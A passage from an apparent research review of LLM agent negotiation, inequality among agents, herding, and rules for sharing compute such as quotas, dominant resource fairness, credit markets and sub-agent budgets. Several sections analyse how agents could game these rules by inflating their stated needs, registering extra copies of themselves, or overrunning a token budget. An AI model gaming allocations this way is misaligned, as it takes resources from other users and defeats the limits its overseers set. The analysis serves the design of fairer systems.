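In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied deals whose total value can vary. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate the quantity and the payment, and only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40. If they don't agree within ten rounds, both get nothing. The table shows average profits when GPT-5.2 bargained with the weaker GPT-5-mini.

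| Seller | Buyer | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $931 | $562 | $1,493 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $680 | $824 | $1,504 |

The total hardly changed when the models swapped roles, but about $250 moved from one side to the other, so the stronger model gained at the weaker one's expense. As a seller, it also held out longer before agreeing.

Much of this advantage disappears when both sides have the better model, but the extra value remains. Buyers got 41.9 percent of the total profit when both agents ran on GPT-5-mini and 37.9 percent when both ran on GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 pair achieved 98.2 percent of the highest possible total profit, compared with 94.0 percent for the GPT-5-mini pair.

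A model that creates a lot of value in a negotiation may still keep little of it. Liang and Xu paired top models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max achieved 98.7 percent of the possible total when it bargained with itself, slightly more than GPT-5.2. But it kept only 27 percent of the profit when it sold to the other two companies' models, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48 percent as a seller. General ability is therefore a poor predictor of which model wins when the models come from different companies.

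The profit each agent lost by waiting mattered more than the model. Both agents knew how much profit each would lose with every extra round. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini were paired, the buyer's share ranged from about 26 percent when waiting was costly for the buyer to about 67 percent when it was costly for the seller. Swapping the models changed the buyer's share by only 17 points. Instructions had much less effect in Project Deal, perhaps because they mostly concerned an agent's manner and didn't change what it stood to lose by waiting.

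### Does the same model gain from more tokens?

A better model may also write more tokens, so these comparisons don't show the effect of extra tokens alone. Liang and Xu come closer by having GPT-5.2 bargain with itself at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. They ran 240 negotiations at each level.

| Reasoning effort | Rounds | Share of possible profit left after the cost of delay | Buyer's share |
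|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.95 | 70.7% | 41.4% |
| Medium | 2.68 | 76.9% | 37.9% |
| High | 2.53 | 78.5% | 36.5% |

With more effort, agents agreed sooner and lost less to delay. The buyer's share did not change significantly (p = 0.11). However, both agents always had the same effort setting, so the test doesn't show what happens when one has more compute than the other.

Some indirect evidence suggests that thinking more would not automatically win an agent a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents that knew the other side's preferences considered them early in their reasoning but didn't reliably do better. Opening offers strongly influenced the final agreements. When the researchers made agents state what they wanted in return for each concession, individual moves looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient.

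Agents with more information sometimes got worse results. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in negotiations where one side knew something the other didn't. When the seller was better informed, the buyer's share of the gains from trade exceeded the seller's by 17 to 41 percent of the total gains, depending on the model.

An agent may also fail to act on what it has worked out. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) gave small models exact thinking budgets in auctions and measured the dollar value of the extra tokens. Some of the loss came from models calculating the best option and then choosing another. Outside negotiation, *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) argues that simply letting a model think longer may not be the best use of compute.

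A direct test would have two copies of one model bargain, one with 1,000 thinking tokens and the other with 10,000, and then swap their roles. If the copy with more tokens earned more in both roles while their combined earnings stayed the same, it would be winning at the other's expense. The result might depend on whether that copy used its tokens to reason for longer or, as in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), to simulate its opponent.

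### Availability, quality and quantity

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) consider what such differences could mean for society and distinguish three ways in which access to agents can be unequal. Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all, which depends on cost, regulation, skills and whether anyone offers one. Quality covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition. Quantity is how many agents someone can run. Project Deal tested only differences in quality, because everyone had one agent.

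Unequal access to agents arguably differs from earlier technological divides in two ways. First, someone who can run many agents has something closer to a workforce than to a better tool. Second, agents compete with each other directly. A person with a weak bargaining agent might pay more when the seller has a stronger one, whereas having a slower computer than the seller doesn't usually raise the price.

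Sharp and colleagues don't think growing inequality is inevitable. Several weaker agents can sometimes outperform a stronger one, especially if they differ from each other. Falling prices could make good-enough agents affordable for most people. Making models free to download would help too, but users would still need hardware and expertise, so those with more resources would keep an advantage. Companies that control data, payments or software could also limit what an agent can do, however good its model is.

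Even a mediocre agent may be a big improvement for someone who had no help before. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and assistants. An agent could compare prices, challenge unfair charges or organize a joint complaint. This could shift power from online platforms to their users, but platforms can block agents and have already sued some developers to keep them out. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, like Sharp and colleagues, describe what could happen but don't measure how large the effects would be.

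### Can the weaker side still gain from trade?

A bad price can still be better than no deal. Suppose a buyer values a lamp at $20 and their agent pays $14, when a better agent would have paid $12. The weaker agent costs the buyer $2, but the buyer is still $6 better off than without the lamp. In the supply-chain experiment, GPT-5-mini earned $562 as a buyer and $680 as a seller against the stronger model, and would have earned nothing without an agreement.

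This argument assumes that an agent can recognize a deal that loses money. Liang and Xu told agents to reject such deals, but on average, 19.2 percent of the deals made by the weakest model from each of the three companies lost money for one side. The rate was 0.6 percent for the middle group and zero for the strongest. Two models that don't reason before answering made most of the losing deals. Each model bargained with itself, so the losses didn't come from a stronger model exploiting a weaker one.

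Zhu and colleagues similarly found that buyer agents running on a small Qwen model exceeded their budgets about 12 percent of the time. People might avoid such losses without a better model by having a simple program check every deal against their limits before it becomes final.

### What if strong agents buy only from each other?

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion with a mathematical model. Agents A and B have a fixed amount of money between them. In each period, A spends a share *p* of its money on B's services and the rest on its own work, while B spends a share *q* of its money on A's services. Each dollar gives A a value of *b* if it buys from B and *a* if it works for itself. In the long run, A holds a share *q*/(*p* + *q*) of all the money, so the value it gets per period is

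V = q × (p × b + (1 − p) × a) / (p + q).

For example, suppose two agents initially split one dollar equally. Each gets a value of 10 per dollar from its own work and 15 per dollar from the other's.

| Spending | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Each works only for itself | 5 | 5 |
| Each buys only from the other | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| B buys from A, but A works only for itself | 10 | 0 |

Trade makes both agents better off, but each would do better still if it stopped buying while the other continued, because it would end up with all the money. Trade is therefore not an equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own spending. Cai and colleagues prove that two agents trade in equilibrium only if buying from the other at least doubles the value each gets for its money.

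They then consider two strong and two weak agents, and assume that every buyer gets more for a dollar from a strong seller than from a weak one. Strong agents never buy from weak ones, because they get more for their money by working for themselves. Any money that weak agents spend on strong ones therefore never comes back to them, and a weak agent that keeps buying from strong ones eventually runs out of money. In equilibrium, the two groups don't trade, so the weak agents don't benefit from the strong ones.

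### Testing the assumptions

This result depends heavily on the assumption that what a dollar buys never changes. In the earlier example of comparative advantage, agent A was better than B at both searching and fixing code, yet gained by leaving the searches to B. In a market, weak agents could cut their prices until strong agents gained by buying from them, but the model's assumption rules this out. The model also leaves out that a weak agent may have something unique to sell. In Project Deal, people with Opus and people with Haiku traded with each other, and someone with a weak agent might own the only bike for sale.

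Another assumption is that a strong agent can keep turning money into its own work at the same rate. An agent that reaches a token cap can't do this, so it has to buy help or leave some work undone. A cap on strong agents could therefore preserve their trade with weaker ones, as long as the strong agents can't get around it by running more copies of themselves.

The agents also care only about the long run. Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, relax this assumption in an example with two people and an AI. The first person has the only unit of money and can buy a service worth 100 from the AI, which never spends the money on either person. Or the first person can buy a service worth 5 from the second, who spends the money back in the next period, so that the first can buy again in the period after that.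 If a reward in the next period is worth a share γ of the same reward today, trading with the second person forever is worth

5 / (1 − γ²).

With γ = 0.9, this is only about 26, so the first person is better off buying from the AI. The figure exceeds 100 only if γ is above about 0.975. A less patient buyer therefore benefits from the AI, but only once, and the second person never receives any money. Yang and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, so the 0.975 threshold can't be applied to real markets.

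Agents in the model also can't make their spending depend on what others do. If A and B in the two-agent example could agree to buy from each other only as long as both kept buying, neither could gain by stopping, and both could get 7.5 instead of 5.

Finally, the total amount of money is fixed, whereas users and developers often refill their agents' budgets. An agent that receives 1,000 credits every day can spend them all on stronger agents' services and still have 1,000 the next day. It would benefit from those services even if the stronger agents never bought anything from it, but it would depend on whoever refills its budget.

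## Does an early advantage grow or fade?

An agent that gets a good deal today may be better placed to get another tomorrow. Whether small leads grow this way depends largely on whether agents that already have more also gain more.

### Fair bets that make one agent rich

In the yard-sale model of trade, wealth becomes concentrated even though nobody has an advantage. In each round, two agents bet a fixed fraction of the poorer one's wealth on a fair coin flip. The bet represents a trade in which one side happens to get the better price. The stake is based on the poorer agent's wealth because neither agent can risk more than it has.

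Suppose the fraction is 20 percent and the poorer agent has 100 tokens. If it wins, it has 120 tokens and bets 24 next. If it then loses, it has 96, the same as if it had lost first and then won. After 50 wins and 50 losses, it would have 13 tokens. It would need to win 55 percent of its bets to keep what it has. A rich agent with 10,000 tokens risks about 0.2 percent of its wealth in such a bet, so its wins and losses nearly cancel out.

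Because the bets are fair, the poorer agent's average result is still 100 tokens. That average combines a few very lucky runs with many in which the agent loses almost everything. As the agent gets poorer, the stakes shrink, which makes recovery harder. Eventually one agent holds nearly all the wealth. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (Wagner, 2025) calls this outcome wealth condensation.

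With two agents, each agent's chance of ending up with everything equals its current share of the wealth. An agent with 51 percent therefore has only a slightly better chance than its rival. But an agent that has fallen to 1 percent has at most a 2 percent chance of ever catching up.

Even a small amount of redistribution changes this result. Suppose each agent pays 1 percent of its wealth in tax after every bet, and the two share the proceeds equally. In a typical run, betting costs the poorer agent about 2 percent of its wealth per bet. Its losses shrink as its wealth nears zero, but it still receives half the tax, or 0.5 percent of all the wealth. The two effects balance when the poorer agent holds about 16 percent of the total. With a tax of 0.1 percent, they balance at about 2 percent, so a very low tax keeps one agent from taking everything but leaves a large gap. A guaranteed minimum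 balance would also let the poorer agent keep betting. Extra advantages for the rich have the opposite effect, and Wagner shows that they can let the starting distribution determine how wealth develops.

How far this applies to AI agents depends on how they earn. Wagner notes that researchers have chosen the rules of such models somewhat arbitrarily and have little data to support them. In Zhang and Shang's worlds, for example, a task yields the same amount of energy however much the solver already has. Suppose A starts with 200 units of energy and B with 100, and both earn 10 a day. After 90 days, they have 1,100 and 1,000. A is still 100 units ahead, but its share of the total has fallen from 67 to 52 percent. A's share would tend to grow only if having more energy helped it earn more, for example by letting it start projects that B had too little energy for.

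### Links that attract more links

Agents can also build up a lead in connections. In preferential attachment, which Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert described in 1999, new links tend to go to agents that already have many. The core of very active accounts on Moltbook may have formed this way, though a snapshot of a network can't show how it grew.

In a simple version, A and B start with one link each, and each agent's chance of getting the next link is proportional to the links it already has. If A gets the first new link, its chance of getting the next one rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Before any new links form, A's long-run share of the links is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The early links largely determine that share, because once there are 100 links, one more changes it by less than a percentage point. Early luck therefore tends to last, but on average a lead in share neither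 grows nor shrinks.

The result depends on β if an agent's chance of getting the next link is proportional to *x*^β, where *x* is the number of links it has and β sets how strongly existing links raise that chance. If A has 100 links and B has 10, a β of 1 makes A ten times as likely to get the next link, so on average A's share of the links stays the same. If β is 0.5, A is only about three times as likely to get it, so B's links grow by a larger percentage and the shares gradually even out. If β is above 1, one agent eventually gets nearly all new links.

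### Stronger models and favored roles

*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, by Yiming Zhang and Vikram Krishnamurthy, studies how language-model agents form links with each other. Each network starts with four agents, split evenly between two types, and develops over 100 steps. Only about half the steps add an agent, so the default settings produce about 54 agents, although the abstract mentions 100. Each agent gets one of five pieces of text that together answer a question.

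At each step, a program picks pairs of agents. One agent in each pair writes a paragraph to persuade the other to work with it. The other then decides how many tokens and extra rounds to grant, and how much reasoning effort. A type of agent counts as influential if others accept a lot of communication from it compared with what it accepts from them.

When the two types differed only in their model, the stronger model usually became more influential. This happened with pairs of models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, and when proprietary models were paired with open ones. But an agent's role could affect its influence more than the strength of its model. Agents in the "explainer" role became more influential than "verifiers", even when the explainers ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the verifiers on the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. In debates, "proponents" had the same advantage over "opponents".

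Agents saw each other's model name and role before deciding, so they may have favored some models because of their names rather than the quality of their messages. Hiding the names would test this.

The program also showed prominent types to others more often. It first picked a type, with a probability that rose with that type's share of past communication, and then picked a random agent of that type. After 100 steps, a type with half the agents and 70 percent of the communication would be picked about 66 percent of the time. Part of the preferential attachment therefore comes from the experiment's design. This part works only between types, since an agent with many links is no more likely to be picked than a newcomer of the same type.

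This assumption alone would not preserve an early lead. Suppose agents had no preference for either type, and one type had 70 percent of the communication after ten steps. By step 100, its share would fall to about 57 percent on average under the program's rule, and to 52 percent if the program ignored prominence. A lasting gap therefore requires a lasting preference for a model or role. The program's rule then enlarges that gap, by a factor of about 2.5 if the preference is slight. Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that each type's share settles at the same level whatever its early lead, but the proof assumes that only one stable level exists.

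To test the effect on accuracy, they froze the networks and let the agents exchange information for five more rounds. Accuracy rose when the central agents were reliable and fell when they were not. They also tested weakening the links from the favored role to the other one, which tended to improve answers when the favored agents were less reliable and worsen answers when those agents were more reliable. The paper plots these effects as curves but doesn't give exact figures. All agents in these tests ran on the same model, so the results don't show whether putting stronger models at the center makes a network more accurate.

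### Do large groups develop elites?

*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) measured who does the work in groups of 8 to 512 agents. In the main experiment, all agents ran on GPT-4o-mini with the same instructions and limits, and worked on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks. The researchers recorded each time an agent delegated a subtask or revised, contradicted or merged earlier claims.

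The last column of the table shows how many equally active agents would produce the same concentration, as a share of the group.

| Agents | Gini coefficient of effort | Share of effort by the most active 10% | Equally active agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.20 | 17% | 88% |
| 32 | 0.25 | 21% | 81% |
| 128 | 0.31 | 23% | 73% |
| 512 | 0.39 | 29% | 64% |

Venkatesh and Cui found that agents had a weak tendency to work on claims that had already attracted activity. They attribute the rise of the most active agents, which they call an intellectual elite, to this preferential attachment. Across four models, β, which measures the tendency, was between 0.07 and 0.16, so a claim with ten times as much activity was at most about 1.4 times as likely to attract more. With β this low, early leads among a fixed set of claims would fade.

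Chance could explain much of the increase in inequality. If eight agents contribute at random, six times each on average, the Gini coefficient is about 0.20. If 512 agents contribute twice each on average, it is 0.39, because some happen to contribute four or five times and others never do. The last column would then show about 88 and 67 percent, close to the reported 88 and 64. Agents in larger groups probably had less to do, since the number of agents per subtask rose from about two to about nine.

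Chance may not explain everything, though. With two random contributions per agent, the most active tenth would do about 24 percent of the work, not 29 percent. Their share also depended on how agents could communicate. It was 17 percent when agents formed a chain and 32 percent when everyone could reach everyone else.

The agents kept no memory between runs, so the study can't show whether an elite would last. It does suggest that a simple rule can make effort less concentrated. When contradictions accumulated, a program made agents merge the competing claims before continuing. This lowered the most active agents' share of the effort and raised task success by 2 to 12 percent, depending on the task and the network.

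### Herding in a music market

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that early luck can last, because they ran the same market many times (*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*). They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and could sometimes see how often others had downloaded them, so the leads they measured belong to songs rather than agents.

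Each AI agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents saw nothing about earlier choices. Others saw how many recommendations each song had, with the songs listed either in random order or with the most popular at the top. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran eight separate markets of 720 agents with each of these two orderings.

The average Gini coefficient of the songs' recommendations was 0.446 without the counts, 0.706 with them, and 0.794 when the list was also sorted by popularity. The counts alone raised it by 0.260, and the counts and sorting together raised it by 0.348. For people in the original experiment, the increases were 0.153 and 0.311. The most recommended songs differed between markets, so quality alone can't explain their success.

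When the list was sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later recommendations better than the songs' own appeal did, for all 13 models. Appeal here means how often agents recommended a song without seeing any counts. For the small model Gemma 3 4B, later recommendations correlated at 0.998 with the first 30 agents' choices and at only 0.118 with appeal.

Unpopular songs that people liked tended to recover. In 15 of the 16 human markets, choices matched the songs' appeal more closely in the second half than in the first. AI agents did not consistently make this correction. Models that scored higher on general benchmarks followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was sorted. The comparison is rough because people listened to music while the AI agents read lyrics.

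Hashemi and colleagues also changed how many songs an agent could read about. When the list was sorted, raising this limit from four to 12 weakened the herding but did not remove it. A higher limit probably leaves room for less popular songs after an agent has picked the favorites. A tight reading limit might also protect leading agents if agents chose whom to consult from a list sorted by past use, but the agents in this experiment chose only songs.

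### Twenty-two agents in a live arena

In October 2026, 22 agents running on different models competed on a public platform called AITRAP, where they earned credits by adding steps to shared chains of reasoning. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (Lei and Lei, 2026) followed them for nine days. The Gini coefficient of their scores, after taxes and refunds, was about 0.58. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.41 to 0.72, because there were so few agents.

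The top four agents' lead shrank quickly. On October 19, they held 97.2 percent of the total score, which implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.79 for 22 agents. Three days later, the top four held about half. But the top ten still held 92 to 93 percent, so most of the share the top four lost went to the agents ranked fifth through tenth.

The platform had changed its rules twice in between. On October 19, it lowered the top tax rate from 98 to 75 percent and raised the bottom rate from 0 to 25 percent. Lighter taxes on the highest earners would not normally reduce their lead. Two days later, the platform increased the rewards for starting new branches and combining old ones, and changed how some agents chose their actions. The two sets of changes came too close together to separate their effects.

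The tax does little to reduce an established lead because its bands reset every day and past earnings are not taxed again. Under the new rates, an agent that earns 600 credits in one day pays 300 in tax, while one that earns 200 a day for three days pays only 150 in total. An agent also receives a share of the reward when others build on its work, so an agent whose early step becomes popular can keep earning from it. Lei and Lei suggest this may help explain why the top ten kept their share.

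The paper's first author runs the platform. The paper says he operates none of the 22 agents, but it describes three contributions he made through one of them.

### Which of these studies had a resource cap?

| Study | What had the lead | Limits | Did researchers vary them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Krishnamurthy | Types of agent | Up to 100 tokens and three extra rounds per interaction | No |
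| Venkatesh and Cui | Individual agents | 4,000 tokens of context, 1,000 per response and 20 steps | No |
| Hashemi and colleagues | Songs | Lyrics of four songs per agent | Yes, raised to 12 |
| Lei and Lei | Individual agents | No token or compute cap reported | No |

The only direct evidence about a cap concerns song popularity. It remains unknown whether a tighter token cap makes one agent's lead over another grow or fade.

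### What can erode a lead?

New agents reduce an early leader's share of links but may not displace it. In the standard model of preferential attachment, one agent joins at each step, and an existing agent's links grow with the square root of the network's size. When a network grows from 100 to 1,000 agents, an early member's links roughly triple, while its share of all links falls by about two thirds. It still has far more links than most newcomers. Joining also takes resources, so a cap on total compute protects existing agents if it leaves nothing for newcomers.

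Liang and Xu found that a better model loses much of its bargaining advantage when the other side has it too, so leads that come from the model itself may not last long if weaker agents can upgrade quickly. But an agent that keeps its role, links and reputation might stay ahead even with a worse model, as the influence of explainers running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite suggests. None of the four studies replaced a model partway through a run, which would test this more directly.

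Resetting quotas erases differences in saved tokens. If agents in the yard-sale model lost their leftover tokens every morning and got equal new budgets, gains from luck could not carry over to the next day. But a reset doesn't erase what agents have already gained by using tokens, such as knowledge of a program.

Suppose an agent needs 5,000 tokens to read a program before it can work on it. With a quota of 10,000 tokens a day, an agent that read the program yesterday has twice as many tokens for work today as a newcomer. With a quota of 6,000, it has six times as many, so a tighter quota makes the early advantage larger. If the newcomer remembers what it read, the two will be equal tomorrow. The lead lasts only if the experienced agent uses today to win something durable, such as a long contract.

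## How do the rules for sharing compute change who gains influence?

A daily reset is one way to divide scarce compute. Other rules let agents use what others leave idle, bid for more, or save and lend what they don't need. The rules differ in how much compute they waste, how fairly they divide it, and who has the discretion to give one agent more than another. Few experiments compare these rules among language-model agents, so much of the evidence comes from mathematics and from computer systems that people share.

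### Equal quotas and max-min fairness

Equal quotas give every agent the same amount of compute, regardless of need. An agent can't lose its quota by displeasing another agent, which protects it from some kinds of dependence. But equal quotas waste compute when agents' needs differ. If three agents each get 30,000 tokens a day and one needs only 12,000, 18,000 tokens go unused even when the other two run out.

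Under max-min fairness, any compute that one agent doesn't need goes to agents that need more. *Congestion Avoidance in Computer Networks with a Connectionless Network Layer* explains that each user gets the smaller of its demand and a common limit, which is set as high as the supply allows. In the example, the limit is 39,000 tokens, so two agents get 39,000 each and the third gets the 12,000 it needs.

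Under both rules, an agent's share depends heavily on who counts as an agent. If all three agents want as much as they can get and one of them registers two extra copies of itself, its share rises from a third to three fifths. Administrators can also give agents different weights, so that an agent with a weight of 2 can get twice as much as one with a weight of 1. Whoever registers agents and sets weights may therefore influence how compute is divided more than any agent does.

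### Dominant resource fairness

Agents usually need several resources at once, in proportions that differ from agent to agent. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extended max-min fairness to this case. An agent's dominant resource is the one for which it needs the largest share of the total supply. The rule makes agents' shares of their dominant resources as equal as possible.

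In a standard example, agents A and B share 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, which is 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors. If A runs *x* tasks and B runs *y*, equal dominant shares require

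2*x*/9 = *y*/3.

The largest numbers that fit are *x* = 3 and *y* = 2, which give each agent two thirds of its dominant resource. The tasks use all 9 processors and 14 of the 18 GB of memory. Neither agent can use the remaining 4 GB without another processor. If each agent got half of everything, A could run only 2.25 tasks and B 1.5.

According to *Per-Server Dominant-Share Fairness (PS-DSF)* (2016), dominant resource fairness was the first rule for sharing several resources that guarantees each agent at least what it could do with an equal split, leaves no agent preferring another's share and gives no agent a reason to lie about its needs. But Metin (2025) points out in *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* that agents can still get more resources by inflating their demands. For example, if agents A and B share processors and memory, and B claims to need 4 GB per task instead of 1, B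 gets 7.2 GB instead of 2. It also gets fewer processors, so it can run only 1.8 tasks instead of 2, and A's output falls to 2.7 tasks.

An agent that cares only about its own tasks has no reason to do this. But B now has 5.4 GB that it can't use, and A needs memory. If agents can trade, B might sell the surplus or exchange it for a favor. Allowing trade may therefore reward lying under a rule that would otherwise reward honesty.

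### Markets with equal budgets

Suppose A and B instead get 100 credits each and buy what they need at prices that balance supply and demand. In the same example, a processor costs 20 credits and a gigabyte of memory costs about 1.1. The table compares the three rules, assuming agents can run fractions of a task.

| Rule | A's tasks | B's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Half of everything | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Dominant resource fairness | 3 | 2 |
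| Market with equal budgets | 4.09 | 1.64 |

A does better under the market because it mostly needs memory, which is cheap. Neither agent would swap purchases with the other, since A's would be enough for only 1.4 of B's tasks and B's for only 0.4 of A's.

But B can gain by lying. If it claims to need 2 GB per task, memory becomes more expensive and the price of a processor falls to 16.7 credits. B can then run 1.8 tasks, while A can run only 3.6. *Multi-resource fairness* (2014) identifies this weakness in proportional fairness, a rule that divides resources the same way the market does here. In a market with many agents, one agent's claims would hardly affect prices.

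*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a market for AI agents that represent people. Each person's agent would get the same amount of a virtual currency and bid for computing power, data, tools or priority in a queue. The proposal builds on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's "envy test", under which a division is fair if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and unspent currency to their own. With equal budgets, a person's wealth would not determine how much their agent could buy, and the bids would reflect how much each person wants something.

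Tomašev and colleagues raise several objections themselves. A more capable agent may bid better or do more with what it buys, so equal budgets don't ensure equal results. This is a serious problem, given the evidence that better models negotiate better prices. People who have no agent, or don't want one to bid for them, would be left out unless the system provided for them in another way. A fair division can also produce less total benefit than the division that maximizes it, a loss economists call the price of fairness.

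Finally, one person could pose as several. If ten people get equal budgets and one registers as five, that person controls 36 percent of the currency (5/14) instead of 10 percent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human being, for example through an iris scan or a network of people who vouch for each other. This would protect equal budgets from fake accounts, but it would give considerable power to whoever issues the proof.

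### Credits for past restraint

Max-min fairness can be unfair over time because it ignores what agents received before. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) gives an example with three agents that each contribute one unit of compute per round to a shared pool. Agents 1 and 2 want two units in every round. Agent 3 wants nothing in the first two rounds and six units in the third. Under max-min fairness, agents 1 and 2 get 1.5 units each in the first two rounds, and all three agents get one unit each in the third. Agents 1 and 2 end up with four units each and agent 3 with one, although all three contributed equally and asked for the same total.

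Zahedi and Freeman propose that agents earn credits when they lend to the pool, and that these credits give them priority when they want the resources back. Agent 3 would then get all three units in the last round, and every agent would end up with three. Agent 3's claim is on the pool, so it gains priority but no power over a particular borrower, whereas a private loan could give it both.

Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule can treat agents alike regardless of their identity, repay lenders in this way, avoid waste and make honesty every agent's best strategy. The rule they recommend, LendRecoup, repays lenders and avoids waste. Under this rule, an agent can't gain by lying within a single round, but an agent that plans ahead may gain from it.

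Repayment can also leave borrowers with no compute. Agents 1 and 2 get none in the last round, which could shut down agents that need some to keep running. An earlier rule, Karma, can prevent this by guaranteeing each agent part of its contribution in every round, but the guarantee slows repayment to lenders. Karma gives priority for the remaining compute to the agents that have received least. If it guaranteed half a unit, agents 1 and 2 would each get that much in the last round and agent 3 would get two units. Agent 3 would then have received two units in total, and the others 3.5 each.

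Agents can also bid with such credits. In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022), users gain credits by letting others go first and spend them when they need a resource urgently. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) illustrates this with two cars that have nine credits each. The car in a hurry bids six and goes ahead of the other, which bids two. Users can't buy these credits with money. The 2022 paper argues that when people can buy and sell credits for road access, wealthy users keep a lasting advantage.

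### Google's market for AI chips

Google already uses a market to divide several hundred thousand AI chips for training models among its teams, as *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes. Company administrators give each business unit a weight, and each unit's administrators give credits to its teams. A program bids on the teams' behalf, and prices adjust about once a minute to match demand with supply. Previously, administrators assigned chips every three or six months, and teams that needed more in between had to negotiate for them.

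Sivan and colleagues argue that rules such as Karma work badly when some requests matter more than others. If two teams want the same chip, Karma favors the one that has had less, even if the other has a much more important job. In a market, the team with the more important job can pay more. For a simplified version with one type of chip, they prove that the market wastes nothing and is approximately max-min fair.

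They also consider it an advantage that administrators can give one team more credits without taking any from another. But the number of chips stays the same. Suppose three teams share 300 chips and spend 100 credits each, so each gets 100 chips. If one team receives and spends another 100 credits, it gets 150 chips and the others get 75 each. The administrator has moved 50 chips without having to decide, or tell anyone, who would lose them. The market removes a lot of negotiation, but administrators still have the power to set priorities, and that power may become harder to notice.

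### Who has discretion under each rule?

| Rule | What agents get equally | Can usable resources sit idle? | Who has discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quotas | Quotas | Yes | Whoever decides who counts as an agent |
| Max-min fairness | Resources, up to each agent's demand | No | Whoever registers agents and sets weights |
| Dominant resource fairness | Shares of the resource each agent needs most | No | Whoever registers agents and sets weights |
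| Credits for lending | Use over time, if they lend and borrow equally | No, under LendRecoup | Agents with credits, over when to use them |
| Market with equal budgets | Purchasing power | No, if prices adjust fully | Agents, over what to buy, and whoever issues the currency |
| Google's market | Nothing by default | No, if prices adjust fully | Administrators who set weights and issue credits |

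An elected allocator has more discretion than agents do under any of these rules, because it can favor itself or a supporter in a single decision. Under the first three rules, a program can calculate each agent's share from the demands and weights. This leaves less room for favoritism, but it also leaves no way to express that one agent's task is more urgent than another's.

### Selling and saving quotas

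If agents can sell their quotas, those that can do more with extra tokens can buy from those that can do less, and both may gain. But an agent that sells its quota may later need the buyer's help. Trade can also concentrate information, as when transferable reading rights allowed a hub to form. Agents may also offer votes or promises in exchange for tokens, which gives those with more tokens influence over other decisions.

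Saving credits lets agents prepare for large projects, but nobody can store unused processor time. Saved credits are a claim on future compute that other agents will have to do without. Suppose ten agents each receive 10,000 credits a day to bid for compute, and nine spend all of theirs daily. If the tenth saves everything for 20 days, it will have 210,000 credits on day 21, while the others have 90,000 between them, so it could buy 70 percent of that day's compute. Expiry dates would prevent this, but they would also encourage agents to spend credits on things they hardly need.

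### Passing budget to sub-agents

If every new agent received its own quota, an agent could increase its resources by creating sub-agents. The conservation rule in *Agent Contracts* prevents this by requiring sub-agents, and any sub-agents they create, to share the original budget.

Ye and Tan suggest three ways to divide a token budget: equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each agent's work, or through requests to a coordinator that limits how much each agent can claim. They recommend keeping 10 to 15 percent in reserve and returning unused tokens to it. For example, with 100,000 tokens and a reserve of 10,000, three agents get 30,000 each. If one finishes after using 12,000, the reserve grows to 28,000, and somebody has to decide who gets these tokens. The conservation rule limits the total but doesn't prevent a coordinator from giving nearly everything to one sub-agent.

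The rule was tested on 50 research topics with a team of three agents. The budgets the program assigned never added up to more than the total. However, one agent used 56,000 tokens despite a limit of 40,000, because the program counts a model call's tokens only after the call ends. A large call can therefore use tokens budgeted for other agents.

In another experiment, two agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 problems. They used an average of 3,461 tokens when limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and 34,606 with no token limit and up to six rounds. The success rate was 52.9 percent with the tighter limits and 60 percent with the looser ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The lower limit on rounds or the reminders about the budget must have reduced token use, because use varied so little among the runs with a token limit that none of them can have come near 50,000.

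### Wealth floors and ceilings

Rules can also set a floor and a ceiling on what an agent may have. *Wealth exchange under ceiling and flooring constraints* (Cao, Motsch and Garcia Umbarita, 2026) studies a model in which randomly chosen agents give one dollar to other randomly chosen agents. An agent at or below the floor *a* doesn't give, and an agent at or above the ceiling *b* doesn't receive. The total amount of money never changes.

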